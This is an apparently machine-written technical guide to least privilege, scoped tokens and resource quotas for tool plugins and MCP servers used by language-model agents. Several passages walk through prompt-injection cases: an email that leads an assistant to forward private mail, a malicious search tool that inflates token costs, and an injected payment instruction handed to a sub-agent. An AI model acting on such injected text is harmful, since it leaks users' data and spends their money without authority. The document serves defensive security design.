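# Least privilege and resource quotas for tool plugins attached to language models

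## What a tool plugin may do and what it may use up

A tool plugin is a program that a language model can call to read data or take actions, such as searching a mailbox, querying a database, writing a file or placing an order. Vendors also use the terms tools, extensions, skills, connectors and MCP servers, which overlap in meaning. A language model on its own only produces text. The software that runs it, called the host, finds plugin requests in that text, passes them to the plugin and returns the results to the model. When the model and host repeat this in a loop, with the result of each call shaping the next, together they form an agent.

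Whoever attaches a plugin gives it permission to perform certain operations on certain data. They also give it a share of the computing resources, money and outside services that those operations use up, though often nobody decides how large that share should be. A quota is any enforced cap on that share. It may be a rate limit (calls per minute), a budget (a total for a task, a session or a month), or a cap on the size or duration of calls or on how many can run at once. A plugin that can read only one folder, but any number of times, has narrow permissions and an unlimited share of resources.

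In 2023 OpenAI opened ChatGPT to plugins from other companies. Each plugin came with a description of the web requests it accepted, and the model wrote those requests. In 2024 Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting hosts to plugins (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). The standard's fifth release followed on 28 July 2026. *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports over 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's development kits, four times the level at the start of the year. Automated builds inflate such figures, so they are a poor guide to the number of users. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review, cites a study that found 177,436 tools in public MCP repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026.

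### One request through the loop

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary to a text file. Suppose the host has a mail plugin and a file plugin.

The host first requests a list of tools from each plugin. Under MCP, the list gives each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which formally lists the inputs the tool accepts. The host merges these lists and sends them to the model with the user's message. The model then writes a call, which is structured text that names a tool (mail search) and fills in its inputs (the event, a range of dates). Writing the call does nothing outside the model. According to the documentation of the Model Context Protocol (2026), the host intercepts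 the call, routes it to the right plugin and returns the result to the model. Before routing the call, the host can check whether the grant covers this tool with these inputs and whether any quota remains.

If the call passes, the mail plugin runs the search using a credential, typically an access token that the mail service issued when the user connected the account. The token carries scopes, which are named permissions such as reading mail without sending it. The mail service checks the token but cannot tell whether the user asked for this particular search. The host adds the matching messages to the text so far, and the model reads the longer text before it writes the next call. Later calls open individual messages and then write the file. The loop ends when the model answers the user without issuing another call, or when the host stops it.

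Permissions and resource use apply at different steps of this loop. The table gives text lengths in tokens, which are fragments about as long as a short word. Most providers also charge for model use by the token.

| Step | Where permissions apply | What the step uses up |
|---|---|---|
| The host lists the tools | The host can leave out tools that the task does not need | Tokens, because each description takes up room in the model's input |
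| The model writes a call | Nothing binding: the model can write a call outside the grant | Tokens, plus processor time and memory wherever the model runs |
| The host checks the call | The host compares the call with the grant and may ask the user | Very little, though a refused call has already cost its tokens |
| The plugin acts | The service behind the plugin checks the credential and its scopes | Processor time and memory on the plugin's machine, the outside service's capacity, and money if that service charges |
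| The result joins the text | The host can shorten or withhold the result | Tokens, now and on each later pass through the loop |

A plugin uses the processor and memory of the machine it runs on. The Model Context Protocol documentation contrasts a file plugin, which the host starts on the user's computer, with a plugin from the company Sentry, which runs on Sentry's platform. A runaway series of calls to the file plugin slows the user's computer, while the same calls to Sentry's plugin use capacity shared with other customers.

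Larger organisations often add a gateway between their hosts and remote plugins as a further checkpoint. The July revision makes this easier because, according to the release announcement of the Model Context Protocol (2026), requests sent over the web must now carry the tool's name in a header. A gateway can then authorise the call, and a rate limiter can count it, without reading the message body. The revision also makes every request self-contained, so any copy of a plugin's server can handle it. This suits large services, but a copy that keeps its own tally will miss the calls that other copies handled. A cap on the total therefore needs one shared count, kept in the gateway, the host or a common store.

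Under the new revision, the plugin itself can also answer a call by requesting more input, such as a confirmation, and the host then repeats the call with the user's answer attached. In the same announcement, a product manager at Supabase, a database company, says this can be used to confirm the cost of a new project before creating it and to confirm a query that would delete data. The same mechanism can therefore help enforce both budgets and permissions.

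### Least privilege

The rule for deciding how large a grant should be is about fifty years old. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for shared computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Their principle of least privilege is that programs and users should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The paper opens with the example of an airline, where a reservation agent can make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply, and a boarding agent can also print the passenger list for his own flights. The airline might withhold that list from the reservation agent so that police requests for it go to a manager.

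Saltzer and Schroeder's first reason for least privilege is that it limits the damage from "an accident or error". It also reduces the number of ways in which privileged programs can interact, and the number of programs that need an audit when someone misuses a privilege. Two of their other principles belong with it in practice. Access should be off until someone has a reason to turn it on (fail-safe defaults), and the system should check every access to every object for authority (complete mediation). They did not regard any of their eight principles as absolute, but treated a violation as a symptom of potential trouble that called for a careful review of the design.

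Their airline example concerns which operations and data a person can reach, and their wording of the principle doesn't mention quantity. But the same paper lists "unauthorized denial of use" as one of three kinds of security violation, along with the unauthorised release and modification of information. An intruder who crashes the system or disrupts its scheduling can stop everyone from working without reading or altering any information. A program can do the same by performing permitted operations too often. Quotas apply the reasoning of least privilege to amounts. The plugin gets the share of resources that the job needs, and the host or the service refuses any request beyond that.

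### When a model writes the call

Programs called other programs long before language models existed, and operating systems, databases and web services already have permissions and quotas for such calls. Calls made by a model are harder to manage with these controls in two ways.

Text that the model reads can steer what it does next. An ordinary mail program stores and displays a message containing the words "forward me the invoices", and unless the programmer made a mistake, nothing in the message changes which instructions run. A model receives the user's request, the tool descriptions and the contents of the mailbox as text, and it has no reliable way to tell which parts are commands. This steering is often useful. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent asked to summarise an issue on GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent opens the page, learns that the issue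 depends on another one, and summarises both. Tool descriptions are an even clearer example, since their purpose is to change how the model behaves. Forbidding the model to act on what it reads would therefore remove much of what makes agents useful.

The number of calls is also not fixed in advance. When a programmer writes a loop that reads ten files, anyone can find that number in the code. Programmers do write runaway loops too, but a reader of the code can notice that the bound is missing. With an agent there is, as Christodorescu and colleagues put it, no fixed program to analyse, because the model in effect composes a new one for each task. It may not compose the same one twice, even for the same task, because it chooses each word partly by random sampling. The email request above might take four calls on one day and forty on another, depending on how many messages match and how the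 model reads them. Each extra pass also makes the model read a longer text, so the computation can grow faster than the number of calls.

### Hostile text and ordinary error

Prompt injection exploits the first of these properties. An attacker places text where the model will read it, and the model follows that text as if it were an instruction from its user. The attacker may type the text in directly, but with plugins it more often arrives indirectly, in an email, a web page or the output of another tool. Surapani and colleagues attribute the problem to the double role of the services that agents call. For example, an agent needs permission to read an inbox, but strangers can leave messages there.

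*LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, from OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes guidance on software security, describes the standard case. A personal assistant has access to a mailbox so that it can summarise incoming mail, but the developer chose a plugin that can also send mail. An attacker sends a message whose text leads the model to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. The plugin has become a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The plugin held every permission used in the attack, but the task never needed the permission to send, which was therefore an excess grant. If the plugin could only read mail, or used a token whose scope covered only reading, the attacker's text could still mislead the model, but the plugin could not send mail.

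Training the model to ignore such text helps, but Christodorescu and colleagues explain why it is not enough on its own. A model that refuses forbidden actions 99 per cent of the time still takes them 1 per cent of the time, and an attacker can search for inputs that make it do so. A mail service that checks scopes correctly will always refuse to send mail for a plugin without that permission, however persuasive the message was. For the same reason, OWASP recommends that the systems behind the plugin, rather than the model, decide what is allowed.

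Such damage does not require an attacker. OWASP defines excessive agency as the weakness that lets unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output cause damage, whatever made the model go wrong, and its list of triggers includes confabulation and poor performance as well as prompt injection. If a user asks the same assistant to tidy up a conversation, the model might misread the request and delete the messages. The deletion, like the forwarding, would use a permission that summarising mail does not require. A filter for hostile text would not catch this mistake, whereas a read-only plugin would prevent both harms.

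Errors lead to misuse of an excess permission only by chance, while an attacker using injection looks for the most damaging call within reach, and so may first target a rarely used permission that errors would hardly ever touch. Least privilege cannot prevent misuse of permissions the task requires, whether the cause is an error or an attack. A plugin that answers mail must be able to send it, so a misled model can send the wrong thing to the wrong person without exceeding its permissions. Rate limits help somewhat. According to OWASP, they do not prevent the harm but reduce the number of bad actions in a given period, which gives whoever is monitoring the system a better chance to notice in time.

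### Denial of service and denial of wallet

Harms from excessive consumption include denial of service and denial of wallet. Denial of service means making a service unavailable to the people entitled to use it, usually by exhausting a resource it depends on. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* describes an attacker who submits an unusually large input that overloads memory and processor, and another who sends so many requests that legitimate users get no answer. Denial of wallet means harming a victim by running up their bill for cloud services that charge by use. The service may keep working normally throughout, and the owner may learn of the attack only from the invoice.

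OWASP's scenarios mostly concern an attacker who sends requests to the model directly. With tool plugins, an attacker can instead leave text where somebody else's agent will read it. If the text induces the agent to repeat an expensive call, the requests use the owner's credentials and are charged to the owner's account, so they look to the outside service like ordinary use by a paying customer. An agent can also run up charges by mistake, for instance when a search keeps failing and the model keeps retrying it with slightly different words.

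Both entries come from the 2025 edition of OWASP's list of risks for applications built on language models. OWASP (2026) published a new edition on 3 August 2026. It ranks prompt injection first, excessive agency third and unbounded consumption sixth, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

OWASP recommends several quotas to guard against resource exhaustion: limits on input size, on requests per user in a given period, on how long an operation may run, and on the number of queued and total actions. A limit on requests per minute keeps a shared service responsive, but an agent that stays just below it all weekend can still run up a large bill. A budget with a hard stop caps the bill, but it also stops the owner's legitimate work once the money is spent, so an attacker who can drain the budget can cause a denial of service instead of a denial of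 wallet.

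## Working out the smallest permission grant

Quotas slow a misbehaving plugin, but a single permitted call can still leak a contract or delete a folder. Whoever attaches the plugin also has to decide which calls it may make and on whose authority.

### Where excess comes from

OWASP traces excessive agency to surplus functions, permissions and autonomy. Its 2026 list keeps the same causes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026).

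Surplus functions are things the plugin's code can do that the task does not need. For example, a developer may want the model to read documents from a repository, but the ready-made plugin can also modify and delete them. Sometimes the whole plugin is surplus, because somebody tried it during development, switched to a better one and never removed it. Open-ended plugins are the extreme case. If a model only needs to save text to a file, a plugin that runs any operating-system command can do that, but it also lets the model run every other command. OWASP recommends a plugin that only writes files.

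Surplus permissions are unneeded access rights in the systems behind the plugin. A plugin whose code only reads a product database may still connect through an account that can insert, change and delete records. Removing functions from the plugin leaves these permissions in place, so a bug in the plugin can still cause any action the account allows, and so can an attacker who takes it over. Restricting only the account is less dangerous but also incomplete. If the account is read-only but the plugin still offers a delete function, the model can keep calling that function, and each refused call uses tokens.

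Surplus autonomy means a high-impact action goes ahead without anyone confirming it. It matters most when the task needs the function and the permission. An assistant that answers mail has to keep both, but the user can still review each draft and press "send".

### Five levels at which to cut

Surapani and colleagues distinguish five levels at which least privilege applies to an agent. The table illustrates them with an agent that handles refunds for a shop.

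| Level | What someone has to decide | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tool inventory | Which tools the model can see | It sees order lookup and refund, but not the tool that edits customer records |
| Invocation | Whether the current step needs this tool | It cannot issue a refund before it has looked up the order |
| Argument | Which objects, recipients, paths or amounts a call may contain | It can refund only this customer's order, up to the price paid |
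| Data | How much of the result goes back to the model | It gets the date and total, without the card number |
| Delegation | What a sub-agent receives | A translation agent gets the text of the complaint and no tools |

Current software protects mainly by limiting which tools the model can see. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an audit of three agent frameworks that all did this, but none checked the argument values of individual calls by default. Hiding the customer-record tool is useful, but a refund tool that accepts any order and any amount can still do most of the damage.

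Arguments can also give data away. Different organisations often run the tool and the agent, and the tool's operator receives whatever the model writes into a call. A restaurant needs to know that a guest cannot eat nuts, but not the medical history that the model found in the user's mail. *ToolMinimize* (2026) describes a program that intercepts each call before the tool runs and rewrites the arguments to leave out unnecessary personal data. It works best when the tool's schema marks the minimum necessary inputs. Otherwise it relies on the cruder distinction between required and optional inputs.

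### The confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory named SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in SYSX, so the operating system let it write to the files in that directory, including BILL, which held the company's billing records. A user gave BILL as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler could write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

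Hardy had trouble finding anyone to blame. The debugging code did what the user asked. It could not refuse to write to other directories, because users had good reasons to send output there. The programmer could not have told it to avoid SYSX, because that name did not exist when the code was written.

A narrower grant would have helped only partly. If the compiler had been able to write to the statistics file and nothing else in SYSX, BILL would have survived, but a user could still have destroyed the statistics file by naming it. The compiler had both its own authority and the user's, but a request to open a file contained only a name and didn't indicate which authority the compiler was using.

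Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies an object and carries permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, but couldn't give it one for BILL because no user had one.

An agent with plugins is in much the same position as the compiler, with an injected instruction in place of the file name. Surapani and colleagues also note that the agent's authority is spread across the user, the operator, several agents and several services, so the service that finally acts may have no record of what the user asked for.

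### One powerful account or a token for one user and one task

Many plugins act for all their users through one shared account. OWASP gives the example of a plugin meant to read the current user's documents that connects through an account with access to everyone's. Suppose Alice uses it, and hostile text in a document leads the model to request Bob's salary review. The document service returns the file because the plugin's account is allowed to open it, so only the plugin's own code could have prevented this. If the plugin used a token issued for Alice, the service would reject the request even if the plugin had a bug. A shared account is convenient because the developer sets up one credential and scheduled jobs can run while no user is signed in, but it makes the security of every user's data depend on the plugin's correctness.

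A token for Alice may still cover everything Alice can do. Such tokens usually follow OAuth, the common standard for letting one program act on a user's account in another. Surapani and colleagues point out that an OAuth scope such as "read files" doesn't specify the purpose of the task, the relevant documents, the number of calls or when the task ends. An OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, lets a token describe a particular transaction. A macaroon is another kind of token, to which the holder can add restrictions. An agent can add a time limit or a maximum number of uses to its own macaroon and give the narrower version to a sub-agent. This only works if the service that checks the token can interpret the added restriction.

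### The relations in symbols

Each permission pairs an operation with an object, as in (read, message 17). Let *U* be the set of permissions the user has, *G* the set granted to the plugin, and *N* the set the task needs.

- Effective authority is *E* = *U* ∩ *G*. A call on the user's behalf should succeed only if the user and the plugin's grant both allow it.
- The excess grant is *X* = *G* \ *N*, meaning everything in the grant that the task does not need.
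- A delegated grant *G*′ must satisfy *G*′ ⊆ *G*. It may shrink at each handover and never grow.

The task can finish only if *N* ⊆ *E*, so the smallest workable grant is *G* = *N*. If the task needs a permission outside *U*, it should fail, because the user isn't entitled to that permission.

When a plugin uses a shared account, each call succeeds if the plugin's grant, *G*, allows it, regardless of the user's permissions, *U*. Tymshare's operating system made the same mistake with its compiler. But it could not have limited everything the compiler did to *U* ∩ *G*, because the compiler had to record its statistics in the SYSX directory, where ordinary users could not write. The intersection should apply to calls that the plugin makes for the user, while the plugin does its own bookkeeping with its own permissions. The plugin therefore has to keep the two kinds of call separate, which capabilities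 make possible.

A plugin whose *G* includes deletion is dangerous when an administrator uses it, even if it seems harmless with a user who cannot delete anything, because the administrator's *U* is much larger. This is a reason to measure excess against the whole grant instead of against what the current user can reach.

*EAIR* (2026) includes a test in which delegation can break the rule that grants only shrink. An employee's assistant can look up only a public staff directory, while a specialist agent can read full records in human resources, finance or security. The employee makes an ordinary planning request that doesn't ask for private data, but the assistant has to consult the specialist to answer it. The specialist replies in free text, which the assistant passes on. If the request to the specialist doesn't include the employee's identity and permissions, the specialist answers using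 its own permissions, and private fields can reach someone entitled only to public ones. The specialist should use only the permissions that both it and the employee hold. Failing that, the record system can restrict which fields it returns.

A set of permissions doesn't specify amounts. An agent can give ten sub-agents the same read permission without using it up, but it has to divide its budget among them.

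### Two harmless grants that are dangerous together

Checking each permission in *G* separately can miss a serious risk that comes from combining them. An agent that can both read private mail and send messages can leak the mail to a stranger, and a message in the inbox may contain the instruction to do so. An agent that can only read the mail has no way to send it out, and one that can only send messages may be a nuisance but has no private data to leak.

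In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) argues that a review should cover what permissions make possible in combination. His measure, effective autonomy, includes everything an agent may do itself and everything that agents it can influence may do. One agent can influence another if it writes to a resource that the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages directly. To keep the analysis manageable, Parisel counts such a link only when the permissions it joins are far enough apart in the organisation.

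The danger remains if the work is split between two agents that can communicate. If a reader *R* has a counted link to a sender *S*, the effective autonomy of *R* is {read private data} ∪ {send data out}, just as if one agent held both permissions. Parisel also asks the organisation to list domains that must stay separate, and flags any chain of influence that connects them.

His condition for a single agent is a cap on the distance between any two actions in its effective autonomy. He arranges resources in a tree that follows the organisation's structure. The distance between actions *a* and *b* on different resources is

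*d*(*a*, *b*) = *F* × 2^−(2*D* + 1),

where *D* is the depth at which their branches meet and *F* is a factor between 1 and 2 that rises with the sensitivity of the resources. In his worked example, one agent writes audit evidence in the operations branch and reads legal holds in the corporate branch. The branches meet only at the root, where *D* = 0, and *F* is 1.75, so the distance is 0.875. The cap is 0.5, and the agent exceeds it although neither permission would stand out in a review of individual permissions.

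In the same example, two agents each stay under the cap. One can write wire transfers and place approvals in a queue, while the other reads the queue and a software release manifest. Parisel flags the pair because an approval in that queue can unlock access to the manifest.

To apply this to mail, an engineer has to enter outgoing mail as a separate resource, far from the private messages. Parisel's formula assigns zero distance to any two actions on the same resource, so if the whole mailbox is entered as one resource, the cap misses the combination of reading and sending mail described above. Parisel acknowledges that the formula ignores the severity of operations. His method also ignores the order and timing of actions, and he demonstrates it on an invented organisation. It is useful for finding configurations that need a closer look, but a clean result does not prove a configuration safe.

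An agent with permission to read and send can leak private data only if it reads the data before sending. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend that the host check each call against what the agent has already read. For instance, a host could allow sending at the start of a task and block it once private data has entered the model's input. Combining read permissions is also risky, because an assistant that reads a user's calendar, location, email and contacts may infer relationships that none of these sources discloses alone.

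### Narrowing a mail plugin step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise this week's invoices. The mailbox holds 20,000 messages, of which 12 are invoices that arrived this week. At the start, the mail plugin can read and delete any message and send mail, using a token for this user that stays valid until the user revokes it.

| Cut | What it prevents | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
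| Offer the model only the search and read tools | A misled model cannot forward or delete mail | The token can still send and delete, so a compromised plugin can too |
| Replace the token with a read-only one | The mail service refuses to send or delete, even for a thief who has the token | The plugin can read all 20,000 messages |
| Limit reading to this week's messages that match an invoice filter | The plugin cannot fetch contracts, password resets or private letters | The model sees the full text of 12 messages, including bank details |
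| Return only the supplier, date, amount and due date | Bank details and most hostile text never reach the model | The remaining fields may be false |
| Forbid the agent to pass the task on | Another agent with wider permissions cannot act on text in an invoice | The agent can still misuse its own grant |
| End the grant after ten minutes, or earlier if the summary is finished | Nobody can use the token next week | Misuse within the ten minutes |

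The invoice filter is the hardest of these cuts to enforce. An ordinary read scope cannot be limited to "this week's invoices", so another component has to check every search and message. If that component only checks what the model writes, a compromised plugin can still use its token to read the whole mailbox. It is safer to put the check between the plugin and the mail service, and to let only the checker hold the broad token. The host should also fix the filter from the user's request before the model reads any mail, since a hostile message could otherwise cause the model to widen it. However, the filter will miss an invoice with the subject line "August statement", and the user may not notice.

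The ban on delegating the task addresses a failure that Surapani and colleagues describe using almost the same request. A user authorises an agent to summarise invoices, and one message contains instructions to make a payment. The agent passes these instructions to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the task was read-only. The payment tool receives a valid credential, every check on the caller's identity succeeds, and the tool makes the payment.

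Time limits need some tuning because a token can expire halfway through a slow task or stay valid long after a quick one. This is why the grant above also ends when the summary is finished.

Even the final grant leaves two problems. An attacker can send a forged invoice, which will appear in the summary beside the real ones, and a user who trusts the summary may pay it. The plugin can also fetch the same 12 messages hundreds of times within the ten minutes, and only a quota will stop that.

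### When nobody knows the needs in advance

The invoice task is unusual because the request nearly determines *N*. Christodorescu and colleagues explain why requests often don't. The developer of a phone app can choose its permissions before release because the app has a fixed purpose, and a reviewer can check them against the code. An agent has no fixed purpose until somebody gives it a task. If a user writes "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done", the smallest grant lets the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, and do nothing else on the site, which nobody could have specified beforehand. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the grant has to change, and by then the agent has read text written by strangers.

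Some of the permissions an agent needs become clear only while it works, as when an issue turns out to depend on another one. The set of permissions it needs then depends on content that an attacker may have written. If the grant expands to follow that content, the attacker can help expand it, but if the grant stays fixed, the agent cannot open the second issue and legitimate tasks fail.

The exact minimum set of permissions is hard to work out at the start of a task, especially in research and programming, where even the user may not know which files or services will matter. This uncertainty still makes broad grants hard to justify, because an upper bound is often obvious. For example, summarising an issue never requires permission to delete the project, whatever the issue contains.

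### Three replies and their costs

One approach is to start with few permissions and add more on request. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes Progent, a system in which a language model drafts rules about tool names and arguments and updates them as the task proceeds. Ordinary code then checks every call against the rules. When the model proposes new rules, a solver (a program that reasons about logical formulas) checks whether they would widen the agent's privileges, and any widening requires approval. In the notation above, a change needs no approval if *G*(new) ⊆ *G*(old).

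Approval requests burden whoever has to answer them. An agent that works overnight has to wait until morning for approval, and a user who sees too many requests stops reading them. Surapani and colleagues warn that excessive requests lead to broad "remember my approval" grants, which restore the excess permissions the system was meant to remove. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends that a confirmation describe the actual effect, such as sending this email to these recipients with this attachment, instead of asking whether to continue.

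Another approach is to write a policy for each task before the agent reads anything untrusted. In *ToolFence* (2026), a separate model sees only the user's request and the tool schemas, and compiles a list of permitted calls. Each entry specifies a tool, an operation, a quota on the number of calls, and where each input may come from. An input can have a fixed value or come from a particular field in the result of a specified earlier call. The agent may freely choose only inputs that carry no authority. For a tool that sends money, the policy could fix the recipient and require the amount to come from a designated invoice field.

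A hostile email cannot influence a policy that was finished before the agent opened the mailbox. But the policy's author had to guess what the mailbox would contain. If an invoice refers to a contract that the policy does not cover, the agent cannot open the contract. The separate model can also misread a vague request and grant too much. Even when the policy fixes the source of an input, the value may be false, because whoever writes the invoice also writes the amount. For follow-up requests, Christodorescu and colleagues note that the host can safely write a new policy if it first clears the agent's context, but the agent then loses what it has learned so far.

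Another way to limit permissions is to show the model only the tools its next step needs. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) gives each tool a contract that lists what it requires, what it produces, how risky it is and which authorisations it needs. The host uses these contracts to plan the steps from the current state to the goal, and reveals tools as those steps need them. A tool that sends mail stays hidden, even if the task calls for it, until a trusted step has confirmed the recipient. An agent that only summarises a message never sees the sending tool.

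The planner also favors safer routes. It scores each step as a base value plus λ times a risk penalty, which is 0 for a low-risk tool, 1 for medium and 4 for high, and picks the route with the lowest total. With a base value of 1 and the default λ of 2, a single high-risk step scores 1 + 2 × 4 = 9, so the planner would choose a route of up to eight low-risk steps over it.

Somebody has to write all these contracts and keep them accurate. Iyer and Babu had two people label the risks, and the two disagreed on cases such as whether creating a draft email is low or medium risk. They settled disagreements by taking the higher label, which is cautious but adds authorisation steps. A missing or wrong contract can also hide a tool that the task needs. The protection fails if text from an email can set the variable that marks a recipient as confirmed, and it does not cover bad arguments or misuse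 once a tool is visible. Iyer and Babu also acknowledge that labels on single tools miss danger that arises from a sequence of calls. Open-ended work poses a more basic problem, because the planner needs a defined goal and a known route to it, much of which, according to the objection, such work lacks.

These replies can be combined so that the riskiest calls get the most demanding checks. Surapani and colleagues suggest narrow tokens and logging for low-risk reads, a check by the service for medium-risk operations, and fresh approval from a person for payments, deletions, external messages and changes to permissions. If its token covers the project, an agent that finds a second relevant issue could then read it without asking anyone, but it would need approval before posting a comment to people outside the organisation.

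## Working out limits on calls, tokens, time and money

To set a quota that stops the mail plugin from repeatedly fetching the same 12 invoices, someone has to work out which resources the calls use and who runs short as a result.

### Who can run short

Runaway calls can use up the payer's budget, the capacity of the machine that runs the plugin, or the capacity of the outside service that the plugin calls. These are different resources, so each needs its own quota.

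| Who runs short | What runs out | The quota that protects them |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever pays | Money, for model tokens and for services that charge by use | A budget for the task and another for the month |
| The machine that runs the plugin | Processor time, memory and disk space | Caps on the size and duration of a call and on how many run at once |
| The outside service | Capacity that its other customers also need | A rate limit shared by every agent that uses the account |

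A tool call that uses very little of one resource can use a great deal of another. A badly written database query may take fifty tokens to write and return a single row, yet occupy the database for an hour. A weather lookup may take a few milliseconds, but if it returns 50,000 tokens and the model processes them forty times, the owner pays for two million tokens.

A limit on the number of calls is a poor substitute for a budget. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) collected reports of overspending from the public issue trackers of agent software and found developers relying on step counters as if these counters capped the bill. Counting the machine's resources separately is also practical. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime (the software layer that an agent runs on) with separate counters for model and tool calls, bytes read and written, processor time, elapsed time and peak memory.

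### Why cost grows faster than the number of calls

On each call, the model normally reads all the earlier tool results again. Suppose a session starts with a prompt of *P* tokens, every tool result adds *T* tokens, and the host calls the model *N* times. The first call reads *P* tokens, the second reads *P* + *T*, and call number *n* reads *P* + (*n* − 1)*T*. Adding up all *N* calls gives

total input = *N*·*P* + (*N*(*N* − 1)/2)·*T*.

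With a starting prompt of 2,000 tokens and results of 1,000 tokens each, the model reads 20,000 + 45,000 = 65,000 tokens in a session of 10 calls. In a session of 50 calls, it reads 100,000 + 1,225,000 = 1,325,000 tokens, about twenty times as many for five times the calls. At an assumed price of $2 per million input tokens, the cost rises from $0.13 to $2.65.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) use the same formula to analyse denial of wallet in *Persistent Billable State*. They point out that the self-contained requests in the July revision of MCP don't change the formula, because the host still keeps the conversation and sends it to the model.

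The formula leaves out the model's own output, which providers usually charge for at a higher rate and which is sent back as input on later calls. It also treats all results as equally long, when one long result can dominate the bill, especially if it arrives early. In a session of 50 calls, a 20,000-token result from the first tool call is included in the input of 49 later calls and adds 980,000 tokens, while the same result just before the last call adds only 20,000.

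An attacker who controls a plugin can increase both the length and the number of calls. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user asks for a report, and a malicious search tool returns 200 partial matches and suggests continuing on page 2. The result fits the tool's schema and looks relevant, so the model calls the tool again for the next page, and the host pays to send the first page again. In their experiments, the total input for such a session was up to thousands of times that of its first call.

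### What caching changes

Many providers store recently processed text and charge less when a new request begins with the same text. Each call in an agent's conversation repeats the previous input and adds something at the end, so most of the quadratic term is billed at the lower price.

If cached text costs a fraction *c* of the normal price, the session costs as much as

(*P* + (*N* − 1)*T*) + *c* × (total input − *P* − (*N* − 1)*T*)

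tokens at full price. The first part counts every token once, when it is new, and the second covers all the repeated readings. The table uses the same *P* and *T* as before and assumes that cached text costs a tenth of the normal price. Discounts differ between providers, and some also charge extra for storing the text.

| Model calls | Tokens read | Equivalent at full price, with caching |
|---|---|---|
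| 10 | 65,000 | 16,400 |
| 20 | 230,000 | 41,900 |
| 50 | 1,325,000 | 178,400 |

Caching cuts the cost of the longest session to about a seventh. But 50 calls still cost almost eleven times as much as 10, because caching shrinks the quadratic term without removing it. A budget that assumes every call gets the caching discount is too optimistic, because if an agent waits an hour for somebody's approval, the provider may discard the stored text and charge full price for the next call.

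The host can also shorten the history by deleting old results or replacing them with summaries. This reduces *T* itself, but it changes text near the start of the input, so the provider has to process everything after the change as new. Shortening is therefore worthwhile only if enough calls remain. Deletion may also remove a fact the agent needs later. When Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods, deletion ruined most tasks that depended on earlier results, while short factual summaries preserved most of them.

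### Rate limits and the token bucket

The usual way to limit the rate of calls is a token bucket, whose tokens are permits rather than text tokens. The bucket holds up to *B* permits and gains *r* per second. Each call uses one permit. If none is left, the call waits or fails.

During a period of *t* seconds, calls can use the permits already in the bucket (at most *B*) and those that arrive during the period (at most *r*·*t*), so the limit is *B* + *r*·*t* calls. *B* sets the maximum burst, and *r* sets the long-run rate. This suits agents, which may read ten files in quick succession and then spend a minute on the answer. A simpler limit of 60 calls per calendar minute would allow 120 calls within two seconds, 60 just before the minute ends and 60 just after.

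Suppose *B* is 10, *r* is one per second and each call costs $0.02. Over a day of 86,400 seconds, the bucket allows 86,410 calls, which cost about $1,728. One call per second may put little load on the outside service, but it leaves the owner with a large bill. To keep the cost to $20 a day by rate alone, the owner would have to limit the agent to about one call every 86 seconds, which would make it too slow to be useful.

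Using a budget alongside the bucket solves this. A $20 budget pays for 1,000 calls, and the bucket spreads them over at least 990 seconds. The owner can lose no more than $20 and has about sixteen minutes to notice a problem. With only the budget, an agent that makes calls in parallel could spend everything within seconds and flood the outside service.

The bucket also doesn't limit how many calls run at once. If every call takes a minute, the settings above let about 70 calls run at the same time, which may be more than the plugin's machine can handle. That machine needs a separate cap on simultaneous calls.

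When the bucket is empty, it is cheaper for the host to wait for a permit and then make the call without involving the model than to return an error. After an error, the model may try again at once, and each attempt means another reading of the whole conversation. Agents that share an account with the outside service should also share a bucket, because ten agents with separate buckets can together make ten times as many calls as one bucket allows.

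### A cap on each agent does not cap a tree of agents

Many agents can start other agents to handle part of a task. Suppose a developer limits every agent to five calls, and each call can start a new agent with the same limit. The first agent makes 5 calls, the five agents it starts make 25, and the 25 agents below them make 125. The three levels make 155 calls in total, although no agent has exceeded its limit. A fourth level would bring the total to 780.

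A cap on depth keeps the tree from growing further, but 155 calls may already be far too many, so the whole tree needs a limit too. One way is to make each agent divide its remaining budget among the agents it starts. In Khan's budget library, splitting a budget uses up the original and produces two smaller budgets that add up to it. If a sub-agent finishes early, its remainder can be merged back. The total never grows, however many agents take part, but a fixed division can waste money because one sub-agent may run out halfway through a difficult search while the others have most of their share left.

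The agents could instead draw on a common pool, so no share sits unused, but one agent can then use up the pool and leave nothing for the others. A common pool also creates a race condition. Suppose the pool holds $1 and two agents each want to make an 80-cent call. If both check the balance before either has paid, both calls go ahead and the agents spend $1.60. The software therefore has to check and deduct in one indivisible step, usually with a lock that makes the second agent wait until the first agent's deduction is done.

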